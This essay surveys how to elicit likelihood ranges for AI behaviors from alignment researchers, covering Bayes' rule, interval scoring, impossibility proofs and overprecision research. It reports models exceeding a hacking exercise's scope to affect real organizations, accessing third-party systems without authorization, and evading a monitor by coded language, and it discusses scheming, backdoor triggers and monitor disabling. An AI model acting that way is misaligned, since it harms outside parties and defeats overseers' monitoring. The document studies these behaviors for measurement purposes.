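# Eliciting likelihood ranges for AI behaviors from alignment researchers

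## What a likelihood range is and why one would ask for it

Alignment research is the study of how to build aligned AI systems, whose goals match what their developers intended. A misaligned system has goals that diverge from those of humans, a definition close to the one in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into "scheming" by AI systems. Researchers cannot yet read a system's goals directly from its internals, so they infer them from behavior. If a model switches off the program that monitors it, how strongly this suggests misalignment depends on how probable the behavior is if the system is misaligned and how probable it is if the system is aligned. Each of these probabilities is called a likelihood. For advanced AI, likelihoods come mostly from expert judgment, and experts often prefer to give a likelihood range, with a lower and an upper value, instead of one number.

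Expert elicitation is the planned collection of such judgments. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) count more than a hundred commissioned applications of its three best-known protocols. No published panel appears to have elicited likelihood ranges for AI behaviors from alignment researchers, so the evidence on how to do it well comes from related work.

### Behavior rates and likelihoods

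The most solid number in this area is the behavior rate, the share of runs of a particular test in which a particular system shows a particular behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The behavior rate was about 21%.

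The rate of nine in 43 applies only to that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into real third-party systems without authorization. To look for more, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Nine in 43 and four in 481 million are consistent because fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts were flagged for review, and the two counts use different thresholds for how serious an incident must be to be included.

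A low rate is also ambiguous, because a system that never shows a behavior may lack either the inclination or the skill. *Lessons from a Chimp* separates propensity from capability in this way, since a system may be inclined to resist being shut down whether or not it is able to.

The likelihood the argument needs is the probability that the test turns up this behavior, supposing a system is misaligned. The 21% is not yet that likelihood, because it is the behavior rate of one model, and whether that model is misaligned is in dispute. It is also easy to confuse the likelihood with the probability that a system is misaligned given that it shows the behavior. The likelihood can be high while that second probability is low, if aligned systems show the behavior nearly as often.

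### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for getting from likelihoods to a conclusion about the system. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Write M for "misaligned", A for "aligned" and B for the behavior. Then:

P(M given B) / P(A given B) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(B given M) / P(B given A)]

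The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the behavior. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the last is the likelihood ratio. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(M given B) equals P(M) × P(B given M) / P(B), and the same holds with A in place of M. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(B), so nobody has to work out how common the behavior is overall.

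In this invented example, an expert judges that a behavior has probability 0.2 to 0.6 if the system is misaligned and 0.01 to 0.1 if it is aligned. The evidence for misalignment is weakest at the low end of the first range and the high end of the second, where the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. It is strongest at the opposite ends, where the ratio is 0.6 / 0.01 = 60. With a 10% prior probability of misalignment, the posterior odds lie between 2/9 and 60/9, which is a probability between about 18% and 87%.

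Most of this wide spread comes from the range for aligned systems. That range, 0.01 to 0.1, looks narrower than the 0.2 to 0.6 for misaligned systems, but it spans a factor of ten, while the other spans a factor of three. So how frequently an aligned system would do such a thing often matters more than whether a misaligned one would do it 20% or 60% of the time.

Not seeing the behavior is much weaker evidence here. The likelihood ratio for its absence ranges from 0.4 / 0.99 to 0.8 / 0.9, which lowers the 10% prior to between about 4% and 9%.

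The prior also matters, and it too is a judgment. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming, that is, plotting against their creators, at about 25%. Scheming is narrower than misalignment, but using 25% as the prior in the illustration would give a posterior between 40% and about 95%. Greenblatt's post, subtitled a quantitative description of an expected change of mind, is a small version of the same exercise, with one researcher instead of a panel.

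### Three things a range can mean

So far "0.2 to 0.6" has gone without an explanation of what its two ends are, and there are at least three candidates.

A likelihood range could be a credible interval for a measurable rate. The expert thinks a given system would show the behavior at some definite rate across runs, and is 90% sure that rate lies between 0.2 and 0.6. When a probability can be read as a relative frequency like this, Hanea and colleagues treat the bounds as percentiles of the expert's own distribution over the possible rates. Researchers could then find out whether the interval contains the true rate by running the test a few thousand times.

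It could instead be a pair of lower and upper probabilities, given by an expert who declines to name a single number. Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The die has at least one star and at most four, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. You could guess 1/3 from the sides you have seen, but that figure wouldn't show that you know nothing about the other three. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk consists mostly of this kind of ignorance and much less of randomness, and that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two.

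Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. A standard image, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is a committee inside one person's head. Each member holds a precise probability, and the range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished cases where a person has a precise belief but cannot introspect it well, or the interviewer fails to elicit it, from cases where the person has no precise belief. Better questions help in the first kind of case, but only more evidence, or more thought about the evidence, helps in the second.

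The range could also be the spread of point estimates from several people, which can be very wide. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.001, a factor of 250. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of range they form. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) point out in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that one set of probabilities can represent a single forecaster's imprecise belief or a collective report from several precise forecasters who disagree.

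This can change what one should do. In another invented case, a developer will withdraw a model if it is more likely misaligned than not. The prior probability of misalignment is 10%, everyone agrees that an aligned system would show the behavior with probability 0.05, and the model has just shown it once. The likelihood range for misaligned systems is 0.2 to 0.6.

Suppose this is one expert's credible interval, the expert's average over the possible rates is 0.4, and everyone agrees that the measured system is representative of misaligned systems. The probability of the behavior in a single run is then that average, so the likelihood ratio is 8, the posterior is about 47%, and the model stays. The interval's width doesn't affect this decision, though it would be a reason to run the test more often.

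If the range gives lower and upper probabilities, the expert has no justification for taking the middle. The likelihood ratio lies between 4 and 12 and the posterior between about 31% and 57%, so the developer's rule gives no answer. The developer has to decide how to act without knowing where in that range the posterior lies. One option is to assume the worst case, which would mean dropping the model.

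If the range instead comes from a panel of six, with three experts at 0.2 and three at 0.6, half the panel would keep the model and half would withdraw it. Nobody believes the average, 0.4. The sensible next step is to ask the two groups what they mean by "misaligned", because misaligned systems could vary a great deal and the groups may well have different ones in mind.

The earlier range of 2 to 60 ignores how the committee members' likelihoods are paired. The encyclopedia's standard rule is to update each member separately, but the end points of the two likelihood ranges don't show which likelihoods belong to the same member. Suppose one member thinks the test rarely provokes anyone and holds likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.01, while another thinks it provokes everyone and holds 0.6 and 0.1. Their ratios are 20 and 6. If all the other members' ratios fall between these two, the posterior from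 a 10% prior runs from 40% to about 69%, far narrower than 18% to 87%, even though the end points of the likelihood ranges are the same. An organizer who collects the two ranges separately can't recover the pairs, so it makes sense to ask for the likelihoods in pairs.

A serious objection to asking for bounds, which Hanea and colleagues consider fair, is that bounds on the probability of a one-off event have no operational meaning, because no observation would show them to be right or wrong. They still advise asking for bounds, on the theory that doing so makes people consider how they might be mistaken, but then using only the best estimate in the calculation. They acknowledge that the theory is a sensible hunch that has had little testing. For likelihoods about AI, using only the best estimate seems to lose useful information, since the estimate would be the same for the die with three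 unseen sides as for a die with two stars on it. But the objection still holds, and it affects which ranges anyone can score honestly.

### Why measurement does not settle it

To estimate the two likelihoods for a diagnostic test, medical researchers count positive results among patients known to have the disease and among patients known not to have it. Doing the same for AI behaviors would require a sample of advanced systems known to be naturally misaligned and a sample known to be aligned, and neither exists.

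In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind study strategic deception, a kind of misaligned behavior in which a system sets out to cause a false belief in order to get some result. They wanted labeled examples for testing deception detectors, but they conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In one of their cases, a model summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide something, or it may only have learned a habit from training. The transcripts look the same either way, and only careful experiments with altered situations could begin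 to distinguish the two explanations.

One fix is to deliberately train an AI model to have a known flaw, then measure how often it misbehaves. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Smith and colleagues were hopeful about this approach at first but became less so. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may just be executing a reflex. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to instill a chosen belief, but checking whether it holds that belief is about as hard as finding out what any other model believes. They could instead wait for misaligned behavior to occur naturally, but real incidents have many possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models show no strategic deception in natural settings.

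Model organisms still provide real data, and experts should take their rates into account. But experts also have to judge how closely a system that a lab deliberately made misaligned resembles one that became misaligned on its own, and the wide ranges come from that judgment.

Evidence that a model is aligned has the same gap, though it gets less attention. A model that passes every alignment test might be aligned, or it might have learned to pass alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this complaint about the benchmark results that companies publish, and adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra rightly calls for far more published evidence, so that outsiders don't have to trust anyone's opaque judgment. Hanea and colleagues likewise insist that expert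 judgment should never replace data one could collect. But someone still has to estimate how probable even better evidence would be under each hypothesis.

### What structure adds to an opinion

People who assess AI risk already make these judgments, mostly in words. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on claims that one form of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the training process was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced another. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument from the report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Bayes' rule requires numbers, and two careful readers may take "somewhat unlikely" to mean quite different ones.

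A questionnaire alone isn't enough either. METR (2026), the evaluation group where Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about model use. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are known to be difficult to get.

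Structured elicitation is meant to address such complaints in advance. Before anyone answers, the organizers specify the system, the test, what counts as the behavior, what "misaligned" means, and what the two ends of the range stand for. Several experts take part. Simulations and experiments reviewed by Hanea and colleagues suggest that five to twelve are enough for a fairly robust average. Each expert gives a first answer privately, so that a senior or loud colleague can't sway the group, and includes written reasons, which show when two people have answered different questions.

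Unlike in an ordinary survey, the organizers score the experts. They do this by including calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn, in the same format as the questions of interest. For AI behavior, a natural choice would be to ask how often a model will show a behavior in tests that a lab is about to run. Hanea and colleagues report that credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts, so a track record is a better guide than credentials. Roger Cooke's classical model also weights the experts by their scores.

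Before seeing the answers, the organizers also have to declare how they will combine them, because otherwise they could choose the method that gives the result they want. In the earlier illustration, one expert gave likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.01, and another gave 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging the likelihoods first gives a ratio of 0.4 / 0.055, or about 7.3, which raises a 10% prior probability of misalignment to about 45%. Averaging the two experts' ratios instead gives 13, which raises it to about 59%. If the rule is to withdraw any model that is more likely misaligned than not, the organizers would withdraw this model only under the second method.

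## Theory: which ranges can be scored honestly

Experts who know the scoring formula can sometimes improve their score by reporting something they don't believe. Suppose a panel's organizers penalize each forecaster by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.30, so this formula rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty.

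Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, removes the incentive to feign certainty. For someone who believes p and reports q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is q = p. For the forecaster above, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for an honest report and still 0.30 for feigned certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better. Most recent work treats the score as a loss, so lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) explains. The Brier score above and the score for intervals are both losses.

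### Scoring an interval for a measurable rate

A central interval of probability 1 − α leaves a chance of α/2 on each side. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth x lies below the lower end l and a 5% chance that it lies above the upper end u. The standard formula is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler:

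score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

If x is inside the interval, the score is its width. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so each point that x lies outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 points of width.

In an invented example, two experts give 90% intervals for a behavior rate, which the organizers then measure at 18%. Each interval's score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses, and lower is better. The first expert said 2% to 10%, which is 8 points wide and misses by 8 points, so it scores 8 + 20 × 8 = 168. The second said 1% to 30%, which contains the measured rate and scores 29. An answer of 0% to 100% would have scored 100, so the first expert did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. One in ten honest 90% intervals should miss, though, so it takes many questions to tell whether an expert has poor judgment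 or was just unlucky.

To see why the formula rewards honesty, suppose the expert raises the upper end by one small step. The wider interval always adds one step to the score. If the truth lies above the interval, the change also brings the interval one step closer to it, which subtracts 20 steps. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score if the expert thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it, and lowering the end improves it if the chance is smaller. The best upper end is the point that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The same argument fixes the lower end. No other interval does as well, unless the expert thinks that values right next to one of the ends are impossible.

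The score penalizes dishonestly narrow ranges more than dishonestly wide ones. If an expert thinks a rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 40%, their honest 90% interval is 2% to 38%, which has an expected score of 38 (lower is better). Widening the interval to 0% to 40% raises the expected score to only 40, while narrowing it to 10% to 30% raises it to 70.

Epidemiologists have used this score on a large scale. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes a hub that the Delphi group ran during the COVID-19 pandemic to collect predictive intervals for cases, hospitalizations and deaths from modeling teams around the world. The hub at first averaged all eligible models. By November 2021 it had switched to the ten models whose interval scores, averaged across several interval levels, were best over the previous 12 weeks, and it gave the better models more weight. Cooke's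 classical model, by contrast, tests all of an expert's calibration answers together instead of adding up a score for each one.

### Small rates and noisy measurements

When the true rate is tiny, even a huge relative error barely affects the score. Suppose a system shows a behavior once in 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.001%, and an expert's 90% interval is 0.1% to 0.2%. Even the lower end is too high by a factor of 100, yet the score is only 0.1 + 20 × 0.099, or about 2.1. An expert who says 15% to 20% for a rate of 18% scores 5, which is worse. This ranking is backwards for Bayes' rule, which works with ratios.

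Taking logarithms of both ends of the range and of the measured rate before applying the formula fixes this problem. With base-10 logarithms, the expert who was off by a factor of 100 scores about 40 and the other expert about 0.12. Experts still get the best expected score by reporting honestly, because the 5th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5th percentile. For behaviors that a system shows almost always, log-odds are better. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)), and on this scale 99% is as far from 99.9% as 1% is from 0.1%. This matters when the rare runs without the behavior are the informative ones.

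The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an expert who gives 0% as the lower end has given an infinitely wide interval, and a test in which the behavior never occurs gives no usable answer. Such a test doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the behavior never occurs in 300 runs, a true rate of up to about 1% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

A measured rate is only an estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's nine runs out of 43 give 21%, but by a standard calculation the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This sampling error weakens the incentive to report an honest range. Suppose an expert's belief about a true rate is a bell curve centered on 18% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The honest 90% interval is about 10% to 26%. If the organizers measure the rate in 50 runs, chance adds an error with a standard deviation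 of about 5.4 points, and the interval with the best expected score becomes about 6% to 30%. An expert who understands this will report the wider interval, and the organizers will mistake it for the expert's belief about the true rate.

They can avoid this by doing 5,000 runs, which makes the error negligible here, or by asking instead in what share of the 50 planned runs the behavior will occur. The experts then have to allow for chance themselves, and the honest answer is again the best one. This wording also helps with zeros. The organizers can add half an occurrence to the count and one to the number of runs, so that zero out of 50 becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%. If they do the same to both ends of the interval and announce this in advance, nobody gains by misreporting.

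### Why the method fails for a one-off probability

Now suppose an expert gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 that a lab will catch its next model sabotaging a safety test before release. The outcome will be either yes or no, so there is no measured rate that could fall inside the range. Applying the interval score to the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, is useless because the best 90% interval is 0 to 1 for anyone whose probability is between 5% and 95%, so nearly everyone would give the same answer.

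Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for ranges is strictly proper, under a natural extension of properness to imprecise probabilities. An expert with a range has one expected score for each probability in the range. They call a rule proper if the honest range does at least as well as any other report under every one of those probabilities, and strictly proper if the honest range also does better under at least one of them. They also prove that a proper rule must give every report the same score.

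The proof, slightly rearranged for a single event and with higher scores counting as better, goes like this.

1. Take an expert who knows nothing and whose honest range is 0 to 1. This range includes the probabilities 0 and 1, at which the outcome is certain. So a proper rule must score the report "0 to 1" at least as high as any other report if the event happens, and also if it doesn't.
2. Take a second expert who believes the probability is exactly 0.3. A proper rule must give the report "0.3" an expected score at least as high as that of "0 to 1", calculated with a probability of 0.3.
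3. By step 1, "0.3" never beats "0 to 1" in either outcome. Its average can keep up only if the two reports score the same in both outcomes.
4. The argument works for any other number strictly between 0 and 1. It also works for any range that contains such a number, because properness requires the range to do at least as well as that number. So all these reports score the same as "0 to 1".

The argument leaves a small gap. A proper rule could still penalize someone who reported exactly 0 or exactly 1 and was wrong, but this exception doesn't help with eliciting ranges.

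The theorem does not assume that the score is continuous, but its definition of properness is strict. If an expert's range is 0.2 to 0.6, one report will often look better under 0.2 and another under 0.6, and the expert has no way to choose between them. Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to this indecision.

### Earlier proofs and their assumptions

Other proofs don't require the honest range to win under every probability. The best known is by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who showed in 2012 that there is no strictly proper scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities that is continuous and gives a single real number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalize the result slightly and spell out six assumptions that cannot all hold:

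- Beliefs can be ranges.
- Inaccuracy is a non-negative number.
- It depends only on the belief and on whether the event happened.
- Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate.
- If an expert considers some belief rational, the expert must also accept any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- Rational experts consider their own belief the only rational one, as far as accuracy goes.

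The clash is easy to see for a single event. We can change one range gradually into another by two routes that share only their endpoints. Along each route, the penalty if the event happens changes continuously from the first range's value to the second's, so each route contains a range with the halfway value. These two different ranges have the same penalty if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, one of them must do at least as well as the other. An expert who holds the one that does no better then has no reason, as far as accuracy goes, to prefer it.

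Dropping the continuity assumption doesn't help, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the score would then jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane instead dropped the assumption that a score is a single number. Konek reports that they built a lexicographic score that is strictly proper for a single event. It compares reports on one criterion and uses another only to break ties. But it's hard to see how organizers would turn such a score into a payment or a weight, which have to be single numbers.

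Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to relax the last assumption, so that experts must consider their own belief rational but not the only rational one. This is logically consistent but has a serious drawback once they add three modest conditions. If every number in one range is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first range must score better. Adding worse numbers to a range can't improve its score, and adding better ones can't harm it. Together, these requirements imply that every range gets exactly the score of some single number inside it. If the rule uses the midpoint, for example, "0 to 1" and "exactly one half" always score the same. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves call this measure useless for an experimenter who wants to find out what people believe.

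*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In its example, you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and defenders of imprecise probabilities say you should adopt that whole range. Schoenfield assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that it changes continuously for precise probabilities, and that no coherent belief is less accurate than another in one outcome without being more accurate in the other. As a precise probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads also rises from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals the range's accuracy. That precise probability must also match the range's accuracy if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one of the two would be worse in one outcome and better in neither. So some precise probability is exactly as accurate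 as the range whichever way the coin lands, and accuracy can't be the reason for adopting the range.

The proof covers only beliefs about a single toss, where someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may get the same score. This restriction matters for elicitation because their answers differ when the question is about a frequency. If they give 90% intervals for the number of heads in 100 tosses, the first should say about 42 to 58 and the second perhaps 5 to 95. If the coin then lands heads 80 times, they score 456 and 90.

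### Replies to the impossibility results

Singh and colleagues look for a solution in how the decision maker uses the forecast and pays the expert. Suppose the decision maker announces in advance the rule for turning a range into a decision, and pays the expert a share of what the decision earns. The expert can then use the rule to compare reports, and an honest range does at least as well as any other. But many other ranges do equally well because they lead to the same decision.

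*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information can be lost when a range is reduced to a single forecast. A forecaster who picks the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score will choose 0.5 whenever the range contains 0.5, and otherwise the end nearest to 0.5. Under this rule, the ranges 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0 to 1 all lead to a forecast of 0.5.

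To get strict properness, Singh and colleagues have the decision maker draw the rule at random after the expert has reported. In a simple version, the organizers draw a weight between 0 and 1, move that fraction of the way from the lower end of the range to the upper end, and apply the Brier score to the resulting number. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6 and a weight of 0.25, the number is 0.3. If the expert uses the same random weight to reduce the range they believe to a single number, the scored number will match theirs at every draw only if they report the true ends of that range.

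The method elicits honest ranges from experts who let the organizers settle their indecision for them, and it isn't obvious that alignment researchers would. An expert who admits to a range of 0.2 to 0.6 but always leans toward 0.4 when pressed will get the best expected score by reporting the single value 0.4 instead of the range.

Schervish and colleagues suggest a simpler method. They keep an ordinary strictly proper score for single numbers and ask which forecasts the expert would find acceptable under it. If a forecast is acceptable when it is the best one under at least one probability in the expert's set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly that set, even if the set has gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds, with a chance of heads of 1/4 or 3/4. The only acceptable forecasts for it are 0.25 and 0.75. A laxer test, which rejects a forecast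 only if some alternative beats it under every probability in the set, also accepts everything in between. Both tests clearly define the expert's range, but neither rewards reporting it truthfully, because the score applies to one forecast at a time and doesn't penalize an expert who lists too many or too few.

Konek questions whether honest ranges are always desirable. If a bet pays 1 when the event happens, someone with the range 0.2 to 0.6 would buy it for 0.2 or less, sell it for 0.6 or more, and do neither at prices in between. They can err by accepting a losing bet or passing up a winning one. Konek's scores add up both kinds of error, with adjustable weights. A score that pushes experts to narrow their ranges may be useful if they are too timid to say anything informative, while public health officials might reasonably want one that pushes experts to widen them. Konek also points out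 that training a neural network to output ranges requires a smooth numerical score, whether or not it is strictly proper.

 

This reply is weak for likelihoods, because the weights can produce ranges that don't reflect ignorance. Suppose each error counts in proportion to the money lost or missed, and losses on accepted bets count four times as much as missed gains. Someone certain that a coin is fair then does best by reporting a range of 0.2 to 0.8. A developer who put 0.2 and 0.8 into Bayes' rule would mistake the organizers' choice of weights for the expert's doubt.

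Another reply, from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, is that ranges were never meant to improve accuracy. For them, the width of a range describes the quality of the evidence, as with Lohn's half-seen die, and can also reflect conflicting expert testimony. Schoenfield's result fits this view because it leaves open the possibility that rationality requires more than pursuing accuracy.

The dispute isn't over. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, some accuracy measures favor imprecision when paired with certain decision rules. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield develop an accuracy-based approach on which it can be rational to move from a range to a precise number without new evidence, but never the reverse. If they are right, organizers can fairly also ask for a best estimate from an expert who has a range, but shouldn't press for a range from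 an expert who has a precise number.

### What to ask

Where possible, organizers should ask about a rate that someone will measure. "In what share of 5,000 runs of this test will this model disable its monitor?" has an answer, and the interval score rewards an honest 90% interval. The question should state the probability level, the number of runs and the scale, since each affects the best answer.

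The likelihood of a behavior in misaligned systems is harder to score than an ordinary one-off probability, because it is conditional on the system being misaligned. If nobody can establish whether a system is misaligned, there is no outcome to score even a single number against. Model organisms help only with narrower questions about the flaws their developers trained into them.

For the target question, organizers can still ask for lower and upper probabilities, but they shouldn't reward experts based on the width of the range, because that would encourage them to report narrower or wider ranges than they believe are right. It would be better to ask for the evidence behind each end and tell the experts that no score depends on the range.

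## Experiments on how people judge intervals and conditional probabilities

A good scoring rule gets experts to report the range they believe, but that range can still be too narrow or in the wrong place. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1960s, mostly by asking students about general knowledge. No published experiment appears to have repeated this work with alignment researchers judging AI behavior, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation.

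### Ranges that are too narrow

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard were among the first to check people's ranges against the truth, using quantities such as US egg production in 1965. Block and Harper (1991) describe the method in *Overconfidence in Estimation*. People name the 25th and 75th percentiles of their belief, which form a 50% interval, and the 1st and 99th, which form a 98% interval. In Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside people's 98% intervals, when about 20 should have.

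Psychologists call it overprecision when people give intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability. Coverage is the share of a person's intervals that contain the true value. In later experiments, the coverage of 90% intervals was typically between 30% and 60%.

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce overprecision. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and not on the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, and these effects canceled out, so their intervals contained the truth about as often as the non-experts' did. If the same holds for alignment researchers, their ranges for a model's behavior will be better centered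 than a layperson's but will miss the true value about as often.

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that some such ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. In an invented example, an expert says an aligned system would show a behavior in 2% to 5% of runs. If this range is 40% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, the right one is about 1% to 10%. With a likelihood of 0.4 for misaligned systems, the likelihood ratio then runs from 4 to 40 instead of 8 to 20.

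Part of the shortfall in coverage could arise because interval widths vary, even if they are right on average. Suppose an expert's errors follow a bell curve, and half of the expert's 90% intervals are 50% too narrow while the other half are 50% too wide. Coverage is then about 79%, because making an interval narrower reduces its coverage more than making it wider by the same amount increases it. Soll and Klayman checked for this effect and concluded that it contributes, but that the main cause is systematically narrow intervals. With the same bell curve, 90% intervals that are always 40% of the right width have a coverage of about 49%.

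Soll and Klayman also compared two ways of asking for an interval. One group gave a single range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Another answered two questions, giving a value they were 90% sure the answer was above and a value they were 90% sure it was below. The two methods should produce the same interval, but people were less overconfident with separate questions, perhaps because they searched their memory twice. This suggests asking researchers first how low a behavior rate could be and why, and only later how high.

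### Producing a range and judging one

People often doubt their own intervals. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments on this. When people judged how likely a 90% interval was to contain the answer, they sometimes said 50% or less, and actual coverage was lower still. The width of the intervals barely changed with the level of confidence in the instructions, so asking a panel for 90% ranges may produce much the same ranges as asking for 50% ranges. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges by asking people which values were improbable instead of which were likely, so it may help to ask researchers for a behavior rate so high that they'd be surprised to see it.

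Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, suggest that people give ranges that are too narrow because they base them on the few examples they recall. Someone asked for the population of Burma, for example, may recall three other Asian countries and be certain that Burma's population lies between the smallest and the largest of theirs. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it has a 1 in 4 chance of being the smallest of the four and a 1 in 4 chance of being the largest, so the "100%" range misses half the time. Hansson and colleagues got the same result in a simulation with data on 188 countries. If the person recalled seven countries, the range would still miss a quarter of the time.

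Narrower intervals have the same problem. If someone recalls four values from a bell curve and uses the middle half of them as a 50% interval, the interval contains only about 34% of new values. A small sample usually spreads less than the population, which by itself lowers coverage to 39%, and its center usually differs from the population's, which lowers coverage further.

The small sample does much less harm when people judge an interval someone else has given them. They can count how many of the countries they recall fall inside it, and the share in a small random sample is right on average. To test this, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce 120 intervals each, at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence, while 20 others judged the probability that those intervals contained the truth. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, report two experiments in which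 overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals instead of producing them. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, developed the explanation into a general model, in which people accurately describe the cases they remember but treat them as representative.

This model of judgment fits forecasts of AI behavior well. A researcher asked how often a new AI model will disable its monitor may recall three published tests and give the spread of their results. Even if the new model is like the old ones, its rate will fall outside that range half the time, and a more capable model may differ from them.

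To apply the remedy, the organizers would show one researcher's range to another and ask how likely the range is to contain the measured rate. If the answer is 60%, they can widen the range and ask again until the answer reaches 90%. This will probably work less well here than it did with countries, because the judge in the simulation recalls a fresh sample of countries, while alignment researchers may all recall the same three papers. A second researcher who knows only those papers will find all three results inside the range and approve it.

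The form of a question about rates can also narrow the range people give. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. People consider the first kind when they think of a coin flip as one of many possible flips. A question about 50 planned runs of a test involves both kinds. In the earlier example, where an expert was unsure whether a model's true rate was 18%, the 90% interval for the measured rate was about 6% to 30% when it accounted for both. If the expert thinks only of chance, they will say about 9% to 27%. It is not known whether researchers make this mistake, but asking them separately about the true rate and the measured rate would reveal it.

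### Whether overprecision is an artifact

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern dispute the usual reading of these results in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. They point to an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a single range and 57% when they gave each end separately. They argue that the single-range question measures people's confidence poorly, since their underlying beliefs should be the same in both cases. In ordinary conversation people try to be informative as well as right. Someone who asks when a parcel will arrive would rather hear "Tuesday or Wednesday" than "some time this month", even though the second answer is more likely to be right.

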